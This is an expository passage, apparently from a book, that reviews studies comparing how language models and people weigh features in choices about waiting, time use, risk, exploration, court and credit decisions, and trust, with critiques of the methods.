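Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave such choices to the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earlier reward was always 1,000 units of a made-up currency in one month. The later reward came between one month and three years after that, and its size corresponded to a yearly interest rate of between 5 and 200 per cent. At 100 per cent, for example, waiting an extra year brought 2,000 units. Goli and Singh asked the questions in 22 languages, with the options in both orders.

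GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 per cent of the time, and this share hardly changed between the lowest and the highest interest rate. When both rewards came on the same date, it picked the larger one 74 per cent of the time, so it could compare amounts, though not very reliably. Goli and Singh conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, with time first. When the dates differed, the size of the reward had a weight of about zero, so there was no trade-off to compare with people's.

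GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, which allowed Goli and Singh to estimate how steeply it discounted the future. Their model of the choices can be written as

$P(\text{later}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\mu}\left[\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1} - t \ln(1+\delta)\right]\right)}$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the earlier and later rewards, $t$ is the extra wait in years, $\mu$ is the noise and $\delta$ is the yearly *discount rate*. This is a logistic regression on two features, the logarithm of the reward ratio and the wait. The discount rate is in effect a trade-off ratio, so differences in noise alone cannot explain a gap between GPT-4's rate and people's.

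GPT-4's discount rates were much higher than people's. Goli and Singh estimated a rate of 119 per cent when they used US dollars in English, so GPT-4 treated $1,000 now as equal to $2,188 a year later. Earlier studies of people with dollar rewards had found rates between 4 and 30 per cent, which would put the later amount between $1,040 and $1,300. With Danish kroner in Danish, GPT-4's rate was 129 per cent, compared with 25 to 28 per cent in two studies of Danes. In the main experiment its rates were close to 200 per cent, but that was also the highest interest rate on offer, so the data don't give a precise estimate.

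Goli and Singh then told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing. It took the later reward 34.5 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent, and responded more strongly to the interest rate. Its discount rate fell to between about 120 and 150 per cent, closer to people's but still much higher. This comparison is less exact because the human studies hadn't asked for explanations, and people who are asked to explain a choice may choose differently.

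GPT-4 was also somewhat more patient when asked in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense, than in languages such as English. Published studies report the same difference among speakers of these languages. GPT-4 could therefore reproduce this difference even though its overall level of patience was far from that of both groups. All these results concern two models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a trade-off ratio can depend on the model and on whether the prompt asks for reasoning first.

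### Dividing up a day

The features in these experiments describe the options, but in Qi and colleagues' study of 4,307 Americans' daily time use, they describe the person: age, sex, education, earnings, race and whether they live with a spouse or partner. A negative weight of marriage on leisure means that married people spend less time on leisure, relative to other activities, than people who live without a partner. It doesn't show that anyone dislikes leisure. A model with the right weights reproduces how time use differs between groups of Americans, which is closer to forecasting than to having human-like priorities of its own.

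Qi and colleagues do start from a theory of choice. They assume that a person with characteristics $X$ divides 1,440 minutes among four activities so as to maximize

$\sum_j (\theta_j \cdot X) \ln h_j$

where $h_j$ is the time spent on activity $j$ and $\theta_j$ is a list of weights that turns the person's characteristics into a value for that activity. Because of the logarithm, each further minute of an activity adds less than the one before. At the best division, moving a minute from one activity to another gains nothing, so $(\theta_j \cdot X)/h_j$ must be the same for all four. Each activity therefore gets a share of the day proportional to its value:

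$\dfrac{h_j}{1440} = \dfrac{\theta_j \cdot X}{\sum_k \theta_k \cdot X}$

Only the relative values of the weights matter, so Qi and colleagues set the weights for "other activities" to zero and measured the rest against them. Taken literally, zero weights would leave no time for other activities, but people spent almost six hours a day on them. The software presumably treated this category differently, so the exact meaning of the weights is a little uncertain.

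The table gives the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the human ones, recalculated from the published estimates.

| Model | Leisure | Sleep and personal care | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.24 |

Claude 3.7 is closest to people on all three activities. But the negative similarities, which seem to show models weighing characteristics in the opposite way to people, depend on two very small groups. The sample contained about 34 Native Americans and eight Pacific Islanders, which Qi and colleagues consider too few for stable conclusions, yet these groups account for 42 per cent of the total deviation between models and people. Without them, all six negative similarities become positive. Qwen 2.5's rises from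 −0.02 to 0.69 for leisure, slightly above Claude's, and from −0.24 to 0.54 for work.

Among the larger groups, the models differed most from people in the weights for being Black and for being married. Black respondents spent relatively more time on work, leisure and sleep than white respondents did, with weights between 0.16 and 0.22. Most of the models' weights were much smaller, and for leisure all five had the opposite sign to the human weight. Married respondents spent relatively less time on all three and more on other activities. The human weight of marriage on work was −0.24, whereas GPT-4o's was 0.05. The prompt that Qi and colleagues print doesn't mention marital status, and a model can't use information that is missing from its input. However, GPT-4o's weight of marriage on leisure was clearly negative, so the prompts they actually used may have included it.

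The cosine similarities and average deviations both leave out the constants, which reflect how a typical day is divided. The models divided the day very differently than people did, leaving very little time for other activities and giving similar round-number schedules to very different people. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which asked for a typical day, whereas at least a quarter of the people had recorded no work at all, presumably because many of them were reporting on a day off.

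Qi and colleagues also tested whether their weights were stable, since economists have long worried that a regression may fail when the conditions that produced its data change. They altered the data slightly, for example by raising the earnings of the lower-paid half or by making marriage 3 percentage points more common among people aged 30 to 44, and estimated the weights again. In all four tests, their weights changed less than those from an ordinary linear regression. After a small change in the racial mix, the cosine similarity between old and new weights was 0.99 for their method and 0.81 for the regression. This shows that the estimates don't depend much on the exact make-up of the sample, but not that they capture lasting priorities, because the tests changed existing records and nobody had to plan a day under new conditions.

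Finally, they tried to correct the two largest differences by adding research findings to the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. For each person, a program searched about 50 statements from published studies and added the three that best matched the person's description. For marriage, GPT-4o's cosine similarity to people across the three activities rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. For being Black, both models' similarities rose slightly but remained strongly negative, at −0.78 for GPT-4o and −0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.

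Each of these similarities is based on only three weights, and many of the weights are close to zero, so small changes can reverse a similarity's sign. GPT-4o's similarity for being Black was −0.83 before the intervention, but it is 0.40 when calculated with the weights from the main experiment. The search also found some unhelpful evidence. For a 53-year-old Black man with an advanced degree, it retrieved three findings about how urban African American adolescents spend their time, including how much time they spend on homework.

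## Do models respond to risk and past outcomes as people do?

In the experiments on prices and waiting times, each question stated what the options offered. But in many real decisions, nobody knows the odds, and people have to learn them from past outcomes. Researchers can then treat those outcomes as features of the choice and estimate how much the latest one counts compared with one from ten rounds earlier.

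### The same bias from different habits

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times in a row. They didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. In one task, option A always paid 0. Option B paid 1 point in 90 per cent of rounds and lost 10 points in the others, so on average it lost 0.1 points per round. People still chose B 71 per cent of the time, and the models chose it between 74 and 90 per cent of the time.

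Psychologists call this *underweighting rare events*, meaning that people who learn from experience choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. In another task, option B usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10, which made it the better option on average. People chose it 28 per cent of the time, and the models chose it between 14 and 49 per cent of the time.

Judging by these averages, the models share a human bias. Horowitz and Plonsky then looked at what players did just after a rare event. When B had lost 10 points, the models rarely chose it in the next round, but one round later they chose it almost as often as before. They mostly picked whichever option had just given more points. Because B gives more points in 90 per cent of rounds, this habit alone would make them choose B about 90 per cent of the time.

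People reacted differently, as their choices in the next round show.

| Result of option B | Chose B next, after choosing B | Chose B next, after choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 1 | 78% | 48% |
| Lost 10 | 67% | 58% |

People became less likely to choose B just after losing 10 points, but more likely to switch to B after avoiding the loss by choosing A. A surprise seems to make people change their choice, even when it favoured the option they had picked. Horowitz and Plonsky report that neither model did this. People were also least sensitive to the loss three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive again. Horowitz and Plonsky think this is because people look for patterns in the sequence.

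To measure how much the previous round mattered, they compared each choice with the choice of an imaginary "recency player", who always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. This player chooses B in about 90 per cent of rounds, so any player who often chooses B will often agree with it by chance. The last column below shows the agreement expected from a player who chose B equally often but ignored the previous outcome.

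| Player | Chose B | Agreed with the recency player | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini, ordinary chat | 85% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemini, all past results in every prompt | 74% | 81% | 69% |
| GPT, ordinary chat | 82% | 91% | 76% |
| GPT, all past results in every prompt | 90% | 98% | 82% |

People agreed with the recency player no more often than chance predicts, while the models agreed with it 12 to 16 percentage points more often. In a task where the two options paid off in opposite rounds, both models in ordinary chat agreed with it every time. People agreed with it 58 per cent of the time, a slight tendency in the same direction.

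One apparent match has another cause. GPT-4o mini in ordinary chat chose B 49 per cent of the time in the task with the rare gain of 10. It agreed with the recency player in only 56 per cent of those choices, but 92 per cent of them fitted a rule of switching whenever the last choice had not gained points. Since A gave nothing and B usually lost a point, this rule makes a player alternate between them. I would not count that as underweighting rare events.

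### Trying an option to learn about it

In these tasks, players saw both payoffs, so they could learn about an option without choosing it. In a *bandit task*, a player sees only the payoff of the chosen option, and so has to balance choosing the option that seems best with trying others that might be better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared the choices of several models with published data from 45 people. Each game lasted ten rounds and had two machines, each with payoffs that varied around a fixed average. The prompt told the model that it was "a real human agent", so the task mixed the model's own choice with role-play.

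The features in this comparison are beliefs, which the researchers calculate from the payoffs. For each machine, they work out an estimate $Q$ of its average payoff and the uncertainty $S$ of that estimate. Both machines start with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. Each new payoff moves the estimate part of the way towards it, by the fraction $S^2/(S^2+10)$, and reduces the uncertainty. The choice model is

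$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2 RU + w_3 \dfrac{V}{TU}\right)$

Here $V = Q_1 - Q_2$ is the difference in estimated payoff, $RU = S_1 - S_2$ is the difference in uncertainty, and $TU = \sqrt{S_1^2 + S_2^2}$ is the total uncertainty. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell) curve, turns the sum into a probability, as the logistic formula does.

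The weight $w_1$ measures how strongly the player follows the estimated payoffs, however uncertain they are. A positive $w_2$ means the player favours the less familiar machine, a tendency psychologists call *directed exploration*. A player with a large $w_3$ chooses fairly randomly while both machines' payoffs are uncertain, and follows the estimates more closely as they become reliable.

Suppose a player has tried machine 1 once and received 11 points. Machine 1's estimate is now 10, with an uncertainty of about 3, while machine 2 still has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. The last column gives the probability of choosing machine 1 again, calculated from each group's average weights.

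| Player | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Plays machine 1 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.48 | over 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.36 | −0.01 | −0.71 | over 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (classed as a thinking model) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 43% |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.86 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.95 | under 1% |

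The standard models would almost always stay with the machine that has just paid, whereas people would try the other one nearly half the time. Among the thinking models, the one that Zhang and colleagues list as Gemini 1.5 Flash has weights close to people's, and the other two explore more than people do. Thinking models also differ from standard ones in other ways, but one comparison kept the model the same. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to "think out loud" changed its weights to 0.00, 0.21 and 0.64, much closer to people's, but had less effect on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

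Comparing the points players won would have given a different impression of which models were most like people. *Regret* is how many points a player loses by not always choosing the better machine. People's regret averaged 11.3 per game, compared with 10.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 10.9 for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights looked least like people's. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the most human-like weights, had a regret of 15.7.

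In a harder task, the average payoffs of four machines drifted over 300 rounds. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about as many points as the 31 people did (1,504 against 1,509). The choice model for this task includes an *uncertainty bonus*, the number of points of expected payoff a player would give up for one more point of uncertainty. The bonus was 0.9 for people and −2.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, as if Gemini avoided uncertain machines. It was negative for every other language model too. Because the bonus is a trade-off ratio, a difference in noise alone would not produce this gap.

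But I doubt that the negative values show a dislike of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also tested a standard algorithm designed to favour uncertain options, and its bonus was −10. The calculation assumes that a machine becomes more uncertain the longer it goes unplayed, because its payoffs drift. The algorithm assumes fixed averages, so it tends not to return to a machine that once paid badly, and the regression counts this as avoiding uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models also behaved at first as if the payoffs were fixed.

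### When the scores differ as well

The small models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment hardly used outcomes from before the last round. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found almost the opposite with stronger models. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players repeatedly draw cards from four decks. Two decks give large rewards, but the penalties outweigh them in the long run. The other two give smaller rewards but are better overall. All five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored higher than the 120 human players.

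Li and colleagues fitted a learning model in which the value $E_j$ of deck $j$ changes after each round $t$:

$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$

$\delta_j$ is 1 if the player drew from deck $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is how good or bad the result was for the player. $A$ is the share of the old value that remains after each round, although Li and colleagues call it the learning rate. After ten rounds, a reward keeps 35 per cent of its effect if $A$ is 0.9, but only 0.1 per cent if $A$ is 0.5. Three other parameters describe how consistently the player picks the highest-valued deck, how sensitive the player is to the size of a result, and how much more losses count than equal gains.

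Every model had a higher $A$ than people did. By Li and colleagues' equation, this means that past outcomes lost influence more slowly for the models, which therefore weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than people did, although the paper's text says the opposite. All the models were also more consistent than people and more sensitive to the size of outcomes, and all except GPT-4o gave more weight to losses.

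The prompts may explain some of the contrast with Horowitz and Plonsky. Li and colleagues had the models write their reasons before choosing, whereas in the earlier experiment the models had to answer with a single letter. Their prompts also listed every earlier round, while people had to remember the results. If people could see the same list, they might forget more slowly too.

The language models drew from the good decks more often than people did, so at least one parameter of the learning model had to differ. Greater consistency alone could have raised their scores. If the learning model is right, the parameters suggest where the difference lies, but they are not independent evidence of a different decision process. Choices between the two good decks are more informative because both decks had the same long-run return, though one had rarer penalties. In the last ten rounds, people drew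 from both about equally. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the other. Individual people may still have had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the average.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten red and blue boxes, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet part of their points on the guess. GPT-4o's total score was similar to people's, but its bets varied less with the odds. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1, while GPT-4o generally bet less than half its points.

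Two other models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to adjust to risk, but the two models may have followed the instructions more literally than people did. The instructions told players to maximize their points, and because any bet on the likelier colour gains points on average, the largest possible bet maximizes the expected score.

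### Stated odds and lists of past results

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether the way a decider learns the odds affects its choices. They gave 360 Americans and 20 models the same choices, such as one between an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Some questions stated the odds. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, so the decider could work out the odds without making repeated choices. Each gamble also had a version with losses instead of gains.

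For each question, Ge and colleagues calculated how often each model and the group of people chose a given option, then correlated these rates across questions. They also included an imaginary decider who always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

The major commercial models formed two clusters. The choices of the thinking models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the payoff maximizer's at 0.86 or more, while those of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with it at less than 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within a cluster and usually 0.6 or less across clusters. None of these models correlated with people at more than 0.42, and the thinking models were the least like people.

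Among open models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the payoff-maximizing cluster, while ordinary chat versions of the same models did not. This suggests that mathematical training is the main cause of the split.

However, all the questions came from only three pairs of gambles. In one pair, a 33 per cent chance of 100 is worth 33 on average, and a 34 per cent chance of 96 is worth 32.64. A model that calculates these averages will pick the first every time, but a person has little reason to prefer either. People's choices correlated with the payoff maximizer's at only 0.14, and Ge and colleagues think this is because they selected gambles on which people tend not to maximize payoff. They also don't report how well one half of their human sample would predict the other half, so we can't easily judge how low 0.42 is.

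Presenting information as lists of past results moved people closer to maximizing payoffs but moved all the commercial models further from it, the thinking models modestly and the others a lot. All these models resembled people more with lists, but for the thinking models this was probably because people had become more like them.

Ge and colleagues then estimated what lay behind the choices, using a version of *prospect theory*, the best-known psychological account of decisions under risk. For a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the value is

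$u = w(p)\,x^{\sigma}$

where $\sigma$ describes how value grows with the size of the payoff, and the function $w$ distorts the probability by an amount that depends on a parameter $\gamma$. If both parameters are 1, $u$ is just the average payoff. The difference in value between two gambles, multiplied by a decisiveness parameter $\beta$, goes into the logistic choice formula.

When the odds were stated, people had a $\sigma$ of 0.87 and a $\gamma$ of 0.79, and GPT-5.1 had 0.87 and 0.81. By this analysis, people and GPT-5.1 treat payoffs and probabilities almost identically but differ in how noisy their choices are. For gains, $\beta$ was 96 for people and 1,000 for GPT-5.1. For losses, it was 0.01 for people, which means they chose almost at random, and 802 for GPT-5.1.

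A second version of the theory, with a single $\beta$ and a separate parameter $\lambda$ for how heavily losses count, led to a different conclusion from the same data. People's $\sigma$ was now estimated at 0.04 and their $\gamma$ at 0.13, so they seemed extremely averse to risk and prone to distorting probabilities, unlike the models. The two versions fit the choices about equally well. When every outcome is a loss, only the product of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ affects the choice, so the data cannot determine each one separately, and the fitting software may change $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ to compensate. Ge and colleagues therefore advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates. Thinking models choose differently from people whatever the parameter values are, but any claim about which parameter explains the difference depends on those values.

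These experiments mostly asked models to make choices themselves. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead asked models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices of a payoff maximizer than to what people had actually chosen. People tend to make a similar mistake, assuming that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour. When models had to infer what someone wanted from that person's choices, their inferences correlated highly with people's inferences.

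### Is there any person who chooses like the model?

Most of these comparisons use group averages. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, instead looked for individual people who resembled a model. In their game, 175 people and five models chose for themselves which of six potions to brew and tried to discover the recipe by trial and error. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B often found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it, while people tended to work through several.

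Molinaro and colleagues matched each run of a model to the most similar person, using measures such as how often a player succeeded, chose an easy potion or repeated their last potion. They also matched each person to the most similar other person. All five models were further from their closest human match than people typically were from theirs. This included Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

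Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to people on several measures, including how often it chose easy potions, but it did not match them closely on all the measures combined. Because success is one of the measures, a model that plays much better or worse than most people will be far from everyone, even if it chooses goals as people do. Repeating the comparison with only the measures of goal choice would show how much of the distance comes from skill.

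## Do models judge cases, people and words by the same features as people?

A court or bank that wants to delegate decisions to a language model needs to know whether the model weighs a case as that institution does, not just whether it resembles people in general. To test this, Weller and Barkett fit the same regression to an institution's past decisions and to a model's decisions on the same cases, then calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. They call this method the Contextualized Alignment Lens Model (CALM).

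Each model ran under three conditions. In the first, it simply decided each case. In the second, the prompt began by describing the institution's weights in words, calling some features strong indicators and others moderate or weak. In the third, the prompt described how the model's own weights had differed from the institution's and told the model to correct itself.

### Ten models and a human rights court

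The first study used the 1,000 fair-trial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. The 45 features covered matters such as delay, legal counsel and the handling of evidence. For five of the ten models, the table shows how similar the model's weights were to the court's, with and without a description of the court's weights in the prompt.

| Model | Without guidance | With the court's weights described |
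|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |

Without guidance, Grok 4.1 Fast (0.84), Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.75) and Gemma 4 (0.71) were also fairly close to the court, while Mistral Large (0.08) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (0.06) were not. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how close it would be to the court.

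The gains in the last three rows are statistically significant, but the gains of the two models that started closest to the court are not. Asking models to correct themselves had less predictable effects. Claude Haiku rose to 0.70, but Grok fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

These gains show that a model can apply weights that a prompt supplies, which is different from having those weights already.

Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation uses 30 points, from ten models under three conditions each. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.71 to 0.93 if the points are independent, but 0.47 to 0.96 if they are worth only ten independent observations. The relationship is probably real, but it is also nearly inevitable, because the lens model equation implies that a judge whose weights suit the outcome better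 will predict it better, as long as the features predict the outcome at all and the judge is reasonably consistent.

The court's weights are an imperfect target because the regression that produced them has an AUC of only 0.714, so a weighted sum of the 45 features misses much of what influenced the judges. Estimating the court's weights separately from two halves of the cases would show how precise they are. If the two halves matched each other no better than the best models match the court, the data would not be enough to distinguish those models' weights from the court's.

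GPT-5.4-mini, the model closest to the court, had also coded the cases. If the models decided from structured profiles that contained only the coded features, it could not have misread a case twice in the same way. But its coding may reflect the model's own associations between features and violations, which would pull the court's estimated weights towards its own. Grok's score was nearly the same, which suggests that any such effect was small.

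### What the credit data record

In the second study, Weller and Barkett tested five models on 600 German credit applicants, half of whom were labelled "good" in the data. The models rated each applicant as a good or bad risk. Without guidance, the cosine similarity between each model's feature weights and the weights behind the labels ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. The models' ratings matched the labels 44 to 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, while a regression on the 20 features reached 71.5 per cent. Describing the weights behind the labels in the prompt raised every model's similarity, but never above 0.21.

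Across models and conditions, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.77, but it fell to 0.36 when GPT-5.4-nano was excluded. Weller and Barkett suggest that similarity predicts accuracy where an institution follows stable public norms, as the court does, but not where its norms are contested. A simpler explanation is that similarity covered a much narrower range in the credit study, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

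Three of the features concern characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects: the applicant's age, foreign-worker status, and a combined code for sex and marital status. Weller and Barkett focused on the last two. They measured the share of each set of weights that fell on each feature, which shows how much the feature counts but not in which direction.

| Feature | Target | Models without guidance | Models with the target described |
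|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign worker | 0.13 | 0.11 | about 0.05 |
| Checking account | not reported | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Loan duration | not reported | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Credit amount | not reported | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The description made the models rely more on the three financial features, but not on the two protected ones. Four of the five models gave foreign-worker status less weight than before, and the fifth gave it the same weight. Weller and Barkett suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid such features, or that the models may be poor at adopting any unfamiliar policy. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the protected features with ordinary ones of similar weight in the target, such as housing (0.16) or property (0.16). If the models also failed to adopt those, the failure would not be specific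 to protected features.

The labels seem to record how borrowers behaved, although Weller and Barkett treat them as a lender's decisions from the 1990s. They cite the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which says only that the data classify people as good or bad credit risks. A corrected version, the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains that the label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. R Documentation's *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank*, which appears to describe the same data, likewise refers to 700 good payers and 300 bad payers.

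If the label is repayment, the target weights show which features were associated with repayment among people the bank had already accepted. They don't describe how the bank decided, because everyone in the file had received a loan and the data contain no refusals. In the lens model, these weights describe the outcome rather than the judge. The regression's AUC of 0.78 then measures how well the features predict repayment, not how consistently the bank applied a policy.

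The low similarities would therefore mean that the models were poor at forecasting repayment in 1970s Germany, not that they disagreed with its loan officers. The weight on foreign-worker status also would not be evidence that those officers discriminated. If the bank had been stricter with foreign workers, those who got a loan might even have repaid more reliably than other borrowers. A model that ignored the feature would be leaving out a statistical pattern, not departing from a discriminatory policy.

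The sample heavily over-represents bad loans, so its 70 per cent of "good" labels is not an approval rate either. Yet Weller and Barkett told Grok in their feedback that it approved too few applicants compared with this rate, and Grok then approved nearly everyone.

The 2019 documentation also warns of severe errors in the older version's coding information. For example, it labels one code "female: divorced/separated/married", but according to the correction, single men have the same code. Such errors don't affect a regression, which gives each code a weight regardless of its label. But if Weller and Barkett used the older labels in their prompts, the language models may have read false descriptions of some applicants, which would lower both the models' accuracy and their similarity to the target.

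Accuracy also doesn't show how strict the models were. DeepSeek approved hardly anyone and GPT-5.4-mini approved most applicants, yet their accuracies were similar, at 52.5 and 48.3 per cent. The older documentation counts accepting a bad borrower as five times as costly as rejecting a good one. On that scale, GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes cost about three and a half times as much as DeepSeek's. Rejecting everyone would have cost slightly less than DeepSeek's mistakes.

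### A sympathetic defendant

CALM can compare only the features in its list, and the list for the human rights court came from legal doctrine. Judges may also respond to things that doctrine tells them to ignore. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o on one of these by repeating an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case.

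The experiment had a *two-by-two* design, with four versions of the case that varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the parties did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies legal rules regardless of how sympathetic the parties are.

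Students who had taken part in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did, so researchers who tested only students would have concluded that the model weighs these factors as people do. GPT-4o may have learned how law is taught and written about rather than how experienced judges practise it, although the experiment can't confirm this.

The human results are also imprecise because there were only 31 judges. If each judge saw one version, each comparison is between groups of about 15 and 16 judges, and the measured difference in how often the two groups decided one way could be off by as much as 35 percentage points in either direction. The judges' response to sympathy must have been large to be detected, but a moderate response to precedent could easily have been missed.

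CALM's regression cannot show whether the judges in Strasbourg also respond to sympathy. A model could match the court's weights on all 45 legal features and still decide differently from the court when an applicant is especially likeable.

### Whom to trust with money or a child

Psychologists commonly divide trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (wishing others well) and integrity (keeping to sound principles). In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) compared how much these qualities count for models and for people. The study has since appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).

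The five scenarios were rating a senior manager, lending money to a friend who is starting a business, donating to a friend's charity, joining a guided trip and hiring a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low on each of the three qualities and stated their sex, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which makes 144 versions. Each of five models from OpenAI and Google judged every version 12 times in every scenario, for a total of 43,200 simulated decisions. About 1,000 people each judged one description in one scenario.

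After naming an amount, such as the size of the loan, each decider rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity in a questionnaire. Lerman and Dover regressed the amounts on these ratings and on the demographic details. The table gives the weights for the loan in dollars. The first three rows show the change in the loan for one extra point on a five-point rating.

| Feature | GPT-5 | Range across the five models | People |
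|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 16,500 | 5,900 to 17,600 | 4,100 |
| Benevolence | −1,900 | −5,600 to 500 | −7,500 |
| Integrity | 9,900 | 4,800 to 14,000 | 8,900 |
| Male rather than female | 5,400 | 1,900 to 7,700 | −4,300 |
| Aged 60 rather than 20 | 23,200 | 10,800 to 34,700 | −4,200 |
| Jewish rather than Christian | 3,000 | 1,700 to 13,900 | 4,500 |
| Muslim rather than Christian | −6,200 | −6,200 to 900 | 3,700 |

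The cosine similarity between each model's weights on the three qualities and people's, calculated from the published estimates, is between 0.71 and 0.82. In the manager scenario, it is between 0.84 and 0.96. People in that scenario gave the most weight to integrity (0.49), less to competence (0.27) and almost none to benevolence (0.01). All five models also gave the most weight to integrity and competence, in one order or the other, but they gave benevolence more weight than people did.

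These weights relate decisions to the decider's own ratings, so they leave out how the description affected those ratings. In the loan scenario, GPT-5 and people gave almost the same weight to a point of integrity. But the high-integrity description raised GPT-5's integrity rating by 2.2 points compared with the low-integrity one, and people's by only 0.5. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives about $22,000 for GPT-5 and $4,400 for people. The wording about integrity therefore had about five times as much effect on GPT-5's decisions, mostly because it changed GPT-5's ratings more.

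The ratings also make people's weights hard to estimate. Although the descriptions varied the qualities independently, people's ratings of benevolence and integrity had correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. In the loan scenario, this overlap roughly doubles the uncertainty of both weights. Benevolence alone had almost no correlation with the size of people's loans (0.01), and its weight is negative only when the regression holds the other features constant. Regressing the amounts on whether each quality was described as high or low, instead of on the ratings, would avoid this overlap.

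Lerman and Dover interpret the correlations among people's ratings as a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to the others. The models' ratings of benevolence and integrity usually correlated less, at between 0.13 and 0.73. Hebrew University says the models judge as if they were scoring separate columns in a spreadsheet. But some people tend to rate everyone high and others tend to rate everyone low, and because each person judged only one description, this alone would make all the ratings correlate. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in this way. If each person had judged several descriptions, the researchers could have separated a halo effect from a tendency to rate everyone high.

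The same difference helps explain why the regressions fitted the models better. In the babysitter scenario, they accounted for 56 to 84 per cent of the variation in the models' answers and 21 per cent of the variation in people's. For donations, the figures were 6 to 26 per cent for models and under 1 per cent for people. The question about money gave no budget or scale, so two people with the same opinion of a friend could name very different sums.

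### Age, sex and religion

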